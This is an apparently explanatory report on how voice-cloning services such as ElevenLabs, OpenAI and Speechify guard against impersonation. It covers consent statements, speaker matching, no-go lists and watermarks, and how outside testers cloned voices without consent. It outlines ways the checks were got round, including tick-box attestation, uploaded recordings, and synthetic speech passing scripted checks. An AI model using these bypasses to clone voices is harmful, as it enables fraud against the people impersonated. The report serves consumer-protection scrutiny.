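# Safeguards against impersonation at voice-cloning companies, and whether they are adequate

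## What can a voice-cloning company do about impersonation, and what did ElevenLabs do?

Voice-cloning software copies a particular person's voice so that a computer can speak any text in it. Several companies sell it as an online service, and customers use it to narrate audiobooks, dub films, and restore speech to people who have lost their voices to illness or accident. Some customers also use it to make real people appear to say things they never said. ElevenLabs, a British company, opened its service to the public in January 2023. Within a week, people were using it for impersonation, and the company has been adding safeguards since.

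### How a clone comes about, and where a company can step in

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular real person. To make one, a customer uploads a recording of that person speaking, called a reference sample, and then types the text to be spoken. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes the company's two products, instant and professional clones. An instant clone leaves the model unchanged. The model takes the reference sample as an extra input each time it generates speech and steers its output towards that voice, so less than two minutes of audio can be enough and the clone is ready at once. For a professional clone, the company fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on the customer's recordings until its parameters fit the voice. This needs at least half an hour of good audio and usually some hours of processing, but it gives a closer, more consistent copy.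 Neither method needs the speaker's cooperation, since a podcast episode works as well as a recording made for the purpose. A non-consensual clone (one that copies a voice without its owner's permission) is therefore technically no harder to make than any other.

A company can intervene at four points. At sign-up, it can practise customer identification, collecting payment details or identity documents so that it can trace misuse to a person. When the customer submits a voice, it can ask about consent, with checks that vary greatly in strength. In self-attestation, the user ticks a box or signs a line claiming the right to clone the voice, and nobody checks the claim. A consent statement is a set text that the speaker must read aloud to show agreement. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes building this step into the software as a "voice consent gate". A consent statement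 alone shows only that somebody read it, so a company can add speaker matching, which uses software to judge whether two recordings are of the same person. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes comparing the spoken consent with the reference sample, so that permission relayed by a third party fails. (Speechify's older procedure asked only for a name and an email address.) A live-recording check requires the user to record the voice on the spot instead of uploading a file. A no-go list holds the voices of prominent people, which the software should recognise and refuse to clone whatever the user says about consent.

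Once a clone exists, the company can screen the text customers enter and block threats or slurs. This does little against fraud, because a plea for money from a relative reads like any other family message. After the audio has left the site, the remaining safeguards are tracing and labelling. A provenance mark is a watermark in the sound, or signed data attached to the file, that shows the audio is AI-generated and where it came from. *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), by the coalition C2PA, describes the main standard for signed data, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that editing, converting or sharing a file can strip off such a record. A watermark may survive because it is in the sound itself. A classifier needs no mark. It estimates from the character of the sound whether a given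 company's model produced it, so it can only return a probability.

### The first week, January 2023

ElevenLabs opened its beta on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia*. Anyone could use the cloning feature, Voice Lab, for free and anonymously. By Sunday 29 January, users of 4chan, an anonymous web forum, were posting clips in celebrities' voices. Joseph Cox, who broke the story for the technology site Motherboard, described a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Cox's evidence that the clips came from ElevenLabs was circumstantial: a post with a large collection of them also linked to the beta. For The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate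 celebrity hatespeech* (2023), reporters confirmed that the software could make such clips by cloning President Biden's voice and having it announce an invasion of Russia. They encountered no safeguards. ElevenLabs did take some action after clips had been made. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) mentions 4chan users who said that the company had already banned them.

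On Monday 30 January, ElevenLabs (2023) responded on Twitter that it could trace any audio back to the user who generated it. It also asked the public about three further ideas: requiring payment details or full identity documents before cloning; having users submit a sample of prompted text to establish their right to a voice; or dropping Voice Lab and reviewing each cloning request by hand. By 1 February it had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, release a tool for detecting its own audio, and ban accounts that others reported for harmful content. The company blamed the trouble on "free anonymous accounts", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, and its measures were consistent with that explanation.

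| Measure | Floated 30 January | Announced by 1 February | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Yes | Yes | Anonymous misuse | Whether the speaker agreed |
| Full identity documents | Yes | No | Anonymous misuse, more firmly than a card does | Whether the speaker agreed |
| Sample of prompted text | Yes | No | Cloning from recordings found online | Whether the reader is the person in the reference sample, unless speaker matching follows |
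| Manual review of every request | Yes | No | Suspicious requests, before a clone exists | Voices the reviewer does not know |
| Public detection tool | No | Yes | Listeners taking a clip for real | Harm before anyone checks the clip |
| Bans on reported accounts | No | Yes | Repeated misuse from one account | The first misuse |

Only prompted text and manual review had any bearing on consent, and ElevenLabs announced neither that week. In the thread that TweakTown quotes, the company wrote that payment details "won't always prevent abuse" but make users less anonymous and force them to think twice. That is a reasonable claim about deterrence, since much of what 4chan produced was jokes and shock material, and few people will attach a credit card to a joke of that sort. But the payment requirement is close to irrelevant as a safeguard for the person whose voice is at stake. A card doesn't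 show whether Emma Watson agreed to anything, so a customer with a valid card and somebody else's recording can still clone the voice.

*Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, an Associated Press story (Lajka, 2023), reported two further objections within a fortnight. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that being able to trace a user does not mitigate the harm. If a fake recording of a chief executive announcing poor profits moves investors to trade, finding the account later does not reverse the trades. The AP's reporters also tried a free online model and within minutes had audio resembling the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence, so anyone put off by one company's paywall could go elsewhere. Free tools limit what any single company can achieve with the measures in the table. They do not make those measures pointless,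 because The Verge credited ElevenLabs with a potent mix of speed, quality and availability, and the company could control availability.

On 20 June 2023, ElevenLabs (2023) released the detection tool it had promised, and announced $19 million in new funding and more than a million registered users. Anyone could upload a clip to the tool, called the AI Speech Classifier, to see how likely it was that the clip came from ElevenLabs. The company said the tool was more than 99% accurate on unmodified audio, a limitation that became important seven months later.

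### The Biden robocall and the no-go list

Shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary of January 2024, voters received automated calls in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote in the primary and to save their votes for November. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024), a Bloomberg report, describes the attempt to identify the software used. Bloomberg ran a recording of the call through ElevenLabs' classifier, which gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was made with ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed the background noise and silences, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Its researchers concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned copy through the same classifier,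 the likelihood rose to 84%.

The gap probably arose because investigators had only recordings of the phone call. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said that the classifier could recognise the company's audio only in the raw file. But Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, ran another copy through the classifier and judged that ElevenLabs was the probable source. A tool whose results depend this heavily on the copy is poorly suited to phone calls, where a cloned voice can do some of its worst damage.

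ElevenLabs traced the clip to an account and suspended the user, according to an unnamed person cited by Murphy and colleagues. It did so only after voters had answered the calls and an outside firm had linked the clip to the company. ElevenLabs already required a credit card to clone a voice when the clip was made. Only five of its 40 employees worked on moderation, though the platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months.

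ElevenLabs then introduced a no-go list. According to its page *What are No-Go Voices?*, the software tries to detect and block clones that sound like prominent public figures, and offenders face anything from a warning to a ban or a referral to the authorities. Unlike payment details, this safeguard applies to the voice itself, before any speech is generated. But 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that the outlet could still clone the voices of Biden and of celebrities such as Taylor Swift.

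In that case, automatic recognition failed to catch a listed voice when it was submitted. Better recognition could fix that, but a no-go list would still protect only the prominent people on it, and not, for example, a grandchild whose voice a swindler copies to get money out of a grandparent. The company also tightened its written rules. In January 2024 it still allowed clones of public figures in obvious parody. Later that year, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) set out a ban on political campaigning and on impersonating candidates.

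### The safeguards in late 2026

ElevenLabs applies its strictest rules to professional clones. Customers may clone only their own voice, and according to the company's *Professional Voice Cloning* guide, they may not clone someone else's even with that person's consent. Someone who wants to let others use their voice must clone it on their own account and share it from there. After uploading the recordings, the customer reads verification lines aloud into a microphone. ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* describes this check, called Voice Captcha, as a way to confirm that the uploaded audio matches the user's voice. It combines prompted text, one of the ideas from January 2023, with speaker matching. A customer who fails every attempt can try again after 24 hours or contact support staff, and ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* provides a way to submit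 documents to a human reviewer.

ElevenLabs says its verification cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the requester, only that the requester was present and took an active part. Under the terms of service, the customer remains responsible for authorised use.

For instant clones, the company's documentation is inconsistent. The explanatory page on cloning states that both products include a voice verification step. The step-by-step guide, ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, includes no such step and relies on self-attestation. The user uploads or records at least ten seconds of audio in total, names the clone, confirms having "the right and consent" to make it, and saves it. The technical reference for programmers, ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice*, partly reconciles the two. When a program submits a reference sample, the reply includes a field stating whether the new voice requires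 verification. The reference gives one case in which it does, when the sample matches a protected voice in the Voice Library, the company's catalogue of shared voices. Most plausibly, verification is conditional for instant clones and most users meet only the tick-box, which is also the only consent check that Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, encountered at ElevenLabs in its 2025 test. If so, an impersonator with a short clip would choose the product with the weaker check, because the product with the stronger check requires half an hour of clean audio.

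Both products have other safeguards. The 2023 payment barrier was still in place in 2025, when ElevenLabs said only users who had verified their accounts with billing details could use its cloning tools. Its *Safety* page now also lists vetting of customers at sign-up, a block on cloning celebrities and other "high risk voices", and monitoring by AI classifiers and human reviewers, with bans and referrals to law enforcement for serious cases. The company concedes there that its safeguards will sometimes miss malicious users and sometimes block honest ones. The page gives no figures for either error, so the safeguards are hard for outsiders to judge. US Senator Maggie Hassan has asked the company about its safeguards.

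In August 2025, the page for ElevenLabs' public *AI Speech Classifier* carried a notice that the tool did not reliably recognise audio from the company's own v3 model. The largest recent change came in June 2026, when the company began to embed SynthID, an inaudible watermark from Google DeepMind, in its audio. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports that the watermark survives trimming, compression, changes of speed and conversion to another file type, and that it complements the signed C2PA data the company already used. The rollout started with speech generated by free users. In *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* (2026), ElevenLabs gave July as the month for extending it to all subscription tiers and products, and confirmed that audio from before June 2026 does not carry the watermark.

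Signed-in users can check a clip with a free Audio Detector, which looks for the watermark first and uses the classifier if it finds none. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* reports that the classifier has a precision of 99% and a recall of 80% on unmodified files. A positive result is therefore almost always right, but the classifier misses one in five of the company's own clips, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a clip was not made with ElevenLabs. The detector also does not find other companies' watermarks, and audio from third-party models on the ElevenLabs platform generally has no watermark. Google's own SynthID tools cannot yet read the ElevenLabs watermark, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*. Fletcher's list of changes that the watermark withstands does not include transmission over a telephone line, which caused the classifier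 to fail in 2024. Even if the watermark survived transmission, the person answering could not check it during the call because they would have no file to upload.

On 17 November 2026 ElevenLabs released a beta version of its watermark check for use in other firms' software. According to details reproduced in Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), when the system can identify the generation that produced a clip, it returns the product, the model and the time, but never the account. Withholding the account protects customers' privacy, but a victim who learns that a clip came from ElevenLabs must still rely on the company or the police to find out who made it.

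## Why did OpenAI hold back Voice Engine, and who can clone a voice with OpenAI now?

ElevenLabs put cloning on sale first and added safeguards after people had misused it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, held its cloning model back. It built the model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs opened its beta, but did not announce it until 29 March 2024. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the announcement, said OpenAI was "choosing to preview but not widely release" the technology. OpenAI has since opened cloning to selected customers, and in October 2026 it let a much larger group make new voices from a written description.

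### The preview of March 2024

Voice Engine copies a voice from a 15-second sample. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, June 2024) explains the method. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text, across many voices, accents and styles. To clone a voice, the model takes the sample and a new text, starts from random noise, and removes it step by step until the result is close to how that speaker would say the words. OpenAI does not fine-tune the model for each speaker, so the method resembles ElevenLabs' instant clone, and any limit on who gets cloned has to come from the company's rules.

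From late 2023, OpenAI tested the model privately with a small group of partners. The education company Age of Learning used it for children's reading material, and HeyGen, which makes video avatars, used it to translate people's speech into other languages in their own voices. Dimagi used it to train community health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal Kenyan language. Other partners used it with people who cannot speak or have lost their speech.

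All partners had to accept OpenAI's usage policies, which ban impersonating a person or organisation without consent or legal right. They also had to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They were not allowed to build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace its origin and monitored how partners used the model.

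Most of these conditions were promises by the partners, and OpenAI described no check of its own on whether a speaker had agreed. Relying on promises can work with a handful of known organisations, which have contracts and reputations to lose. It would not work with the public, so the ban on tools for individual users was probably the most important condition. Without it, a partner could have offered voice cloning to anyone, and choosing partners would have done little to limit who could use it.

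OpenAI also said that any broad deployment of synthetic voices should include a no-go list and voice authentication to verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. ElevenLabs had only just introduced a no-go list, and a tick-box for instant clones falls well short of authentication.

OpenAI also recommended that banks phase out voice authentication for account access, since a good clone may pass for the customer. It called for governments to explore policies to protect people's voices, for the public to learn what AI can fake, and for the industry to speed up work on tracing where audio comes from.

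### Preset voices

OpenAI was already selling speech made with Voice Engine while it held back cloning. The model powered ChatGPT's Voice Mode from September 2023, with voices OpenAI had chosen in a process involving professional actors, talent agencies and casting directors. In November 2023 it released a text-to-speech service for developers with six preset voices. According to OpenAI, a professional actor had recorded a 15-second sample for each one.

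By offering only preset voices, OpenAI avoids relying on customers to get consent. It supplies all the reference samples and knows the actors, so developers don't have to upload recordings or attest that the speaker consented. They also can't offer a voice of their own, which many companies want to do. OpenAI kept this restriction when it moved to GPT-4o, a model that generates audio directly.

OpenAI's limits on access lasted well over a year. In March 2025, The Decoder reported that developers still could not create or clone voices, though OpenAI planned to allow custom voices later. It also reported that GPT-4o appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. According to BGR, only a short list of partners could use the cloning tool more than a year after its announcement.

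### Cloning from a recording since December 2025

OpenAI slightly widened access to voice cloning on 15 December 2025, when it added support for "custom voices" for eligible customers (OpenAI, *Changelog*). A week later, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, described the feature as a way for organisations to speak to customers in their own brand voice, and gave safety as the reason for limiting it. The limit was still in place in September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) directs interested customers to the sales team and does not list the eligibility criteria.

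OpenAI's current guide to custom voices sets out the procedure for an approved customer:

1. The speaker records a consent statement, choosing from fixed versions in 16 languages. In it, the speaker claims ownership of the voice and agrees to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The recording may contain nothing else, and any departure from the wording makes it fail.
2. The customer uploads this recording and receives an identification number for the consent. The same consent can cover several attempts with the same speaker.
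3. The customer uploads a separate reference sample and cites the consent number. The sample may last up to 60 seconds and must contain at least five seconds of actual speech. An earlier version of the instructions, in OpenAI's *Text to speech*, capped samples at 30 seconds.
4. OpenAI compares the speakers in the two recordings and rejects the request if they differ. Otherwise it saves the voice. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

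The fixed wording matters because hardly anyone will have said that sentence in a podcast or voicemail. Speaker matching then checks that the voice saying it matches the reference sample. Together, these steps come close to the voice authentication OpenAI called for in 2024 and are much stricter than self-attestation.

These safeguards still rely heavily on the customer's honesty. The guide has no live-recording check, since the customer uploads both recordings as files. A match shows only that the two recordings appear to contain the same voice, not who the speaker is or what the customer told them. The consent statement also omits the customer's name and the purpose of the voice, so an actor who reads it for a booking assistant has agreed, as far as OpenAI's check goes, to a model that could say anything. In 2024, partners had to obtain *informed* consent, which a standard sentence cannot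 show. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on which customers OpenAI selects, and outsiders cannot judge that selection without knowing the criteria.

OpenAI's guide, technical reference and service terms do not mention a no-go list of prominent people's voices, though the company may run one without publicising it. The omission is not very serious for voices made from recordings, because a customer would need a statement in the prominent person's own voice, and access is not yet broad in the sense OpenAI meant in 2024.

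### Voices from a description

The second way to make a voice is much more open. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI released prompt-to-voice to all customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, according to its *Changelog*. The customer describes a voice in up to 2,000 characters, covering qualities such as accent, apparent age, pitch, texture and pace, and the system generates one to fit. According to *Create voice*, OpenAI's technical reference, customers need a consent number only when they start from a recording. A description needs none because there is usually no particular person whose consent would be relevant.

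Creating a voice is free, and an organisation can keep up to 100. The voices work only in GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, but OpenAI has let every organisation connect GPT-Live to outgoing phone calls since 2 November 2026.

Customers using OpenAI's prompt-to-voice feature may not impersonate others, ask for an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, or create children's voices. They must tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated and leave watermarks and other marks of origin in place. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add that nobody may use the feature to reproduce a person's voice without express consent and all necessary rights, and that customers must hold their own users to the rules on disclosure and marks of origin. OpenAI also excludes the feature from its indemnity, which covers certain legal claims against customers.

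| | Voice Engine partners, 2024 | Voices from recordings, late 2026 | Prompt-to-voice, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | A few chosen partners | Eligible customers, through the sales team | All API customers |
| Speaker's consent | Partner must obtain it | Consent statement and speaker matching | No check; the terms require consent for copying a real voice |
| No-go list | Named as a condition for broad deployment | None documented | None documented |
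| Voices made by an app's own users | Banned | Not addressed in the guide | Allowed, within the limit of 100 |
| Telling listeners | Required | Required | Required |
| Watermark | On all Voice Engine audio | Announced for GPT-Live audio | Announced for GPT-Live audio |

The watermark is SynthID, which ElevenLabs adopted in June 2026. By 31 July, OpenAI had added it to supported GPT-Live audio and released a public tool for checking files, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Voices made from recordings also work through OpenAI's other speech interfaces, which that update does not cover. Monitoring is harder to compare because the current guide does not describe any monitoring of what customers make their voices say. The guide also allows GPT-Live speech under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not store a customer's content, so there may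 be no stored audio to examine after a complaint about such a customer.

The missing no-go list matters most for prompt-to-voice. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that *any* broad deployment should have one, and a feature open to every API customer is a broad deployment. Voice authentication requires a recording from a speaker, which prompt-to-voice doesn't use, but a no-go list can still apply because it compares the finished voice with those of prominent people. OpenAI has described safeguards that prevent GPT-Live from imitating real people in ChatGPT, where it uses predefined voices, but for prompt-to-voice it documents only a rule against asking for such imitations. How much this matters depends on how closely a description can approach a known voice, and OpenAI's guide includes no figures on that. The danger to private individuals is probably small, because a written description is a poor substitute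 for a recording when a scammer wants to sound like someone's grandchild.

### Was it right to hold back?

OpenAI argued that it should hold back Voice Engine because institutions needed time to adapt. The argument has some force. A bank that stops accepting voices as passwords, as OpenAI recommended, protects its customers against every cloning tool, including free ones that no company controls. Such changes are slow, and an announcement can prompt them without the tool being released. OpenAI had begun warning people privately even earlier, with demonstrations to senior policymakers from the summer of 2023. Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford University and a former White House cybersecurity official, told Wright (2024), in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, that OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by waiting for more guardrails. A BGR writer worried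 about ordinary people as well as criminals, such as someone who clones a friend's voice for fun. Restricted access works best against that kind of misuse, since few people would contact a sales team to play a prank.

In GZERO Media's *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, a commentator who had heard a prototype copy their own voice about a year earlier argued that nobody needed a limited trial to understand the dangers. Criminals were already imitating children's voices to get money from their parents, and the Biden robocall had already happened. This is a good objection to using the preview to discover risks, but it is not an argument for releasing Voice Engine. The commentator wanted independent assessment of voice models and the same requirements for companies that move quickly as for those that choose to wait.

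The more damaging objection is that others were already selling the capability. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the announcement that several start-ups sold voice cloning, some of them to the public. Ina Fried, in Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices* (2024), expected similar tools with fewer safeguards to be available whatever OpenAI did. ElevenLabs had been offering to recreate real people's voices since January 2023, so OpenAI was not keeping a new danger off the market. Wright's article wrongly stated that ElevenLabs could not do this, and made the same claim about Speechify.

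Holding back therefore gave society less time to prepare than OpenAI's argument suggests. Banks and families already faced cloned voices, and regulators were responding. In February 2024, a month before Voice Engine became widely known, the US Federal Communications Commission outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes.

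The decision still had some value because of OpenAI's reach. By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice and dictation features, and a cloning button in ChatGPT would have reached many who would never have looked for a specialist site. Waiting also let OpenAI have a consent procedure in place when it widened access to cloning, whereas ElevenLabs had to add its checks to a service that people were already abusing. But OpenAI never made clear what would count as enough time. Salama's post on the wider access of December 2025 reports no findings from the preview and doesn't mention whether banks had stopped relying on voices.

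## What did testers find when they tried to clone voices without consent?

Most of what outsiders know about consent procedures at ElevenLabs and OpenAI comes from the companies' own documents. Since 2024, journalists and advocacy groups have also tested voice-cloning products by opening ordinary accounts and submitting recordings of people who took no part in making the clone. They got clones from most of the companies they tested, often by ticking a box. They did not test OpenAI's cloning because it is open only to selected customers.

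### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports published the fullest of these tests on 10 March 2025. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how the researchers chose six companies that offered free or cheap cloning and had varying safeguards. At each one they tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* reports that they also read the privacy policies and asked the companies about security, their use of voice data and how they prevented unauthorised clones. The prices below come from NBC Miami.

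| Company | Consent check | Details needed from the customer | Price of a clone | Result with existing audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | Payment details | $5 | Clone made |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name, email address or both | Free | Clone made |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name, email address or both | Free | Clone made |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name, email address or both | Free | Clone made |
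| Resemble AI | Live-recording check | Payment details | $1 | Clone made, but a poor likeness |
| Descript | Consent statement | Name, email address or both | Free | Not accepted without the statement |

The first four companies made the clone on the researchers' word alone. A TechRadar writer had an even easier time with PlayHT's phone app, making a clone without starting the paid trial (*I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app*). The app also supplied ready-made clones of Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

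Resemble AI's live-recording check failed because the software did not distinguish a person speaking from a recording of that person. But the researchers did not find the resulting impersonation "compelling", according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript's check worked better because it required a consent statement that the colleague's existing audio did not contain. Consumer Reports noted, though, that synthetic speech from another service could satisfy the requirement, since Descript's check, like Resemble AI's, did not establish that a living person was at the microphone.

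Coverage of the study gives two different totals for the companies that failed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts four that did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* also gives four. NBC counted five with safeguards that were easy to bypass. The totals differ because four companies had no technical check at all, while the fifth, Resemble AI, had one that the researchers defeated easily. Including Resemble AI is perhaps a little harsh, given how poor the clone was. But a strict reader could also include Descript, making six, since IT Brew reports that its check was easy to get round too.

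In their privacy policies, some companies also reserved the right to train their models on customers' voice data or share it with third parties, although a few told Consumer Reports that their actual practice was more protective. When a customer clones someone's voice without consent, that data is a recording of a person who has never seen the policy.

### The companies' replies and Consumer Reports' advice

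Some of the six companies, including Speechify, never answered Consumer Reports' questions. ElevenLabs did, and according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, it pointed to signed C2PA data in its audio files, customer screening, Voice Captcha, and a no-go list covering hundreds of public figures. These are real measures, but they would not have changed the result, because Voice Captcha protects professional clones, the no-go list does not cover a Consumer Reports employee, and signed data only helps after the cloned audio has been generated. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation, which is hard to reconcile with the test results.

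The study covered only six products at one point in time and relied on companies' own statements about how they handle data. It did not test no-go lists, because the voice it used was not a famous person's. The researchers chose the six products for their range of practices, so "four out of six" is not an estimate for the whole industry.

Consumer Reports consulted computer scientists and specialists in media forensics on its recommendations. It wanted companies to confirm the speaker's consent, for example with a recording of a unique script, and to collect a credit card number as well as a name and email address. It also asked them to block clones of influential people and refuse text containing phrases common in scams or sexual content. For audio already in circulation, it recommended watermarks and a public tool from each company for identifying its own output. More drastically, it suggested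 that companies consider giving up do-it-yourself cloning and supervising each clone, with a contract that settles who is liable for misuse. In its summary, Gradient Flow adds that companies should train only on recordings whose speakers agreed to it, and should not reuse customers' voice data.

Descript already had something close to the unique script, so its result is a fair guide to what that recommendation would achieve. It would stop people who have only found a recording online and slow down others. Grace Gedye, the policy analyst who led the work, made a similarly modest claim, saying that companies could make non-consensual cloning "a bit harder". Collecting credit card details does less, since ElevenLabs already did this and still cloned the colleague's voice.

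Consumer Reports also urged regulators to act under existing consumer protection law, and later petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. More than 75,000 people signed the petition, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

Not all of the products have changed since the Consumer Reports tests. ElevenLabs now watermarks its audio but still relies on self-attestation for instant clones, according to its guide. Lovo was offering more than 500 voices in 100 languages in April 2026, when Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to it and three other companies to ask about their safeguards. In her letters, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hassan cited the Consumer Reports findings as evidence that companies could do more. She did not write to Descript, PlayHT or Resemble AI, and it is unclear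 whether those three have changed their checks. Speechify has changed its procedure, and another consumer group has tested the new one.

### Speechify in July 2026

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worked with law students from the University of California, Los Angeles, to test Speechify. It published the results on 27 July 2026 in a complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general. The testers opened accounts on the free and paid tiers of Speechify's ordinary text-to-speech product, and on Speechify Studio, which makes higher-quality audio and offers cloning.

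Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that Studio showed a script for the speaker to read aloud but accepted recorded speech from testers that did not match it. Consumer Reports had earlier found only self-attestation, and the script looks like the sort of check it had recommended. Studio also accepted uploaded files, for which the script was irrelevant. The only other safeguards were a tick-box and a space for a name, and Studio did not verify the name.

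Speechify's failure is more basic than the ones at Resemble AI and Descript. Telling a live voice from a good recording is technically hard, but comparing spoken words with a script needs only ordinary transcription software, which two of Speechify's competitors were already using for this purpose in 2024. The testers also did not encounter the speaker matching that Speechify's documentation describes.

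Speechify may have included the script only to give people something to say while they record. The Consumer Federation infers from the prompt itself that Speechify was promising to verify consent. If Speechify never meant the script as a safeguard, the accusation of deception is weaker, but the voice's owner is no better protected, because the only check left is self-attestation.

The testers cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure, Joe Biden, using a recording of a speech. They then had the Biden clone deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024. Two and a half years after that call made Biden's cloned voice notorious, a cloning service still did not recognise the voice or the message.

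The testers also entered texts modelled on known scams. In one, a caller demanded card details to release a parcel over an unpaid fee of $1.45. In another, a boss stuck in a meeting asked for five $100 gift cards and photographs of the codes. A third claimed to come from the tax authorities. In the fourth, a sobbing grandchild needed $5,000 for bail and begged the listener not to tell Mom and Dad. Speechify voiced all four without a warning. Text screening misses a lot of fraud, but these scams were obvious, and a filter that looked for gift card codes or urgent bail payments could have caught some of them.

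Speechify advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its blog and offered the voice in its product under the name "Mr. President". The Consumer Federation found no sign that Obama had agreed to it. Consent checks on uploaded recordings don't protect people whose voices are supplied by the company itself.

Opening a Speechify account took only an email address. The paid subscription was not a dependable barrier, though the complaint is not entirely consistent about when Speechify required payment. It lists cloning as a feature of the paid Studio plans, which start at $19 a month and, the Consumer Federation says, bill for a year at once. But it also reports that people could use a Studio clone in the free product without subscribing.

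These findings come from an organisation that wants regulators to act against Speechify, and no court or agency has tested its claims. The document is headed "Draft Complaint" and does not state how many attempts the testers made or how many failed. It also concludes that Speechify does not moderate content. A handful of unflagged texts cannot establish that, although Speechify's terms do say that it does not systematically review what users submit. The main observations are easier to trust, because anyone with an account could repeat them. Speechify does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly.

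### The tests of 2024

Testers found the same weaknesses a year before Consumer Reports did. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested six tools: Descript, ElevenLabs, Invideo AI, PlayHT, Speechify and Veed. Researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements, such as an admission of election fraud, in the voices of eight politicians. Of 240 attempts, 193 (80%) produced a convincing recording, 25 were blocked and 22 sounded unconvincing.

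Speechify and PlayHT each produced convincing fakes in all 40 attempts, Invideo AI in 38, Descript in 34, Veed in 27 and ElevenLabs in 14. Overall, 80% of the 240 attempts succeeded. But each tool had to clone only eight voices, and once it had cloned a voice, it could usually make that voice speak all five statements, so the test is closer to 48 independent attempts than 240.

All 25 blocked attempts were at ElevenLabs, whose no-go list prevented cloning of the voices of all five American and British politicians but none of the three from the European Union. This is good evidence that such a list can work for the people on it. *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, reports that ElevenLabs said there was "further work to be done" and hoped competitors would add similar features. The other five companies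 did not respond to NPR.

A month later, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* described tests of eight tools, most of which needed only an account, a sample and a ticked box. Descript and Veed made users read a set text and checked the words by transcribing the recording, but speech generated by a rival's cloning tool passed this check. The exception was Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, handled requests individually and required a signed agreement, much like the supervised cloning that Consumer Reports later suggested. That process can work for a studio with a budget, but it is probably too slow and expensive for someone who wants to narrate a video.

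Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called the successful attempt to get past its check "an unrealistic use case". Anyone able to do it already had a non-consensual clone from another tool and would gain little from a second. This is a reasonable defence of Veed, and it puts the blame on services that accept any recording. But Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concluded that a few vulnerable tools make all of them more vulnerable. Veed also said it had begun blocking the voices of well-known politicians and celebrities.

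Speechify was in all four tests, from May 2024 to July 2026, and had no working consent check in any of them.

### How much fraud passes through these products?

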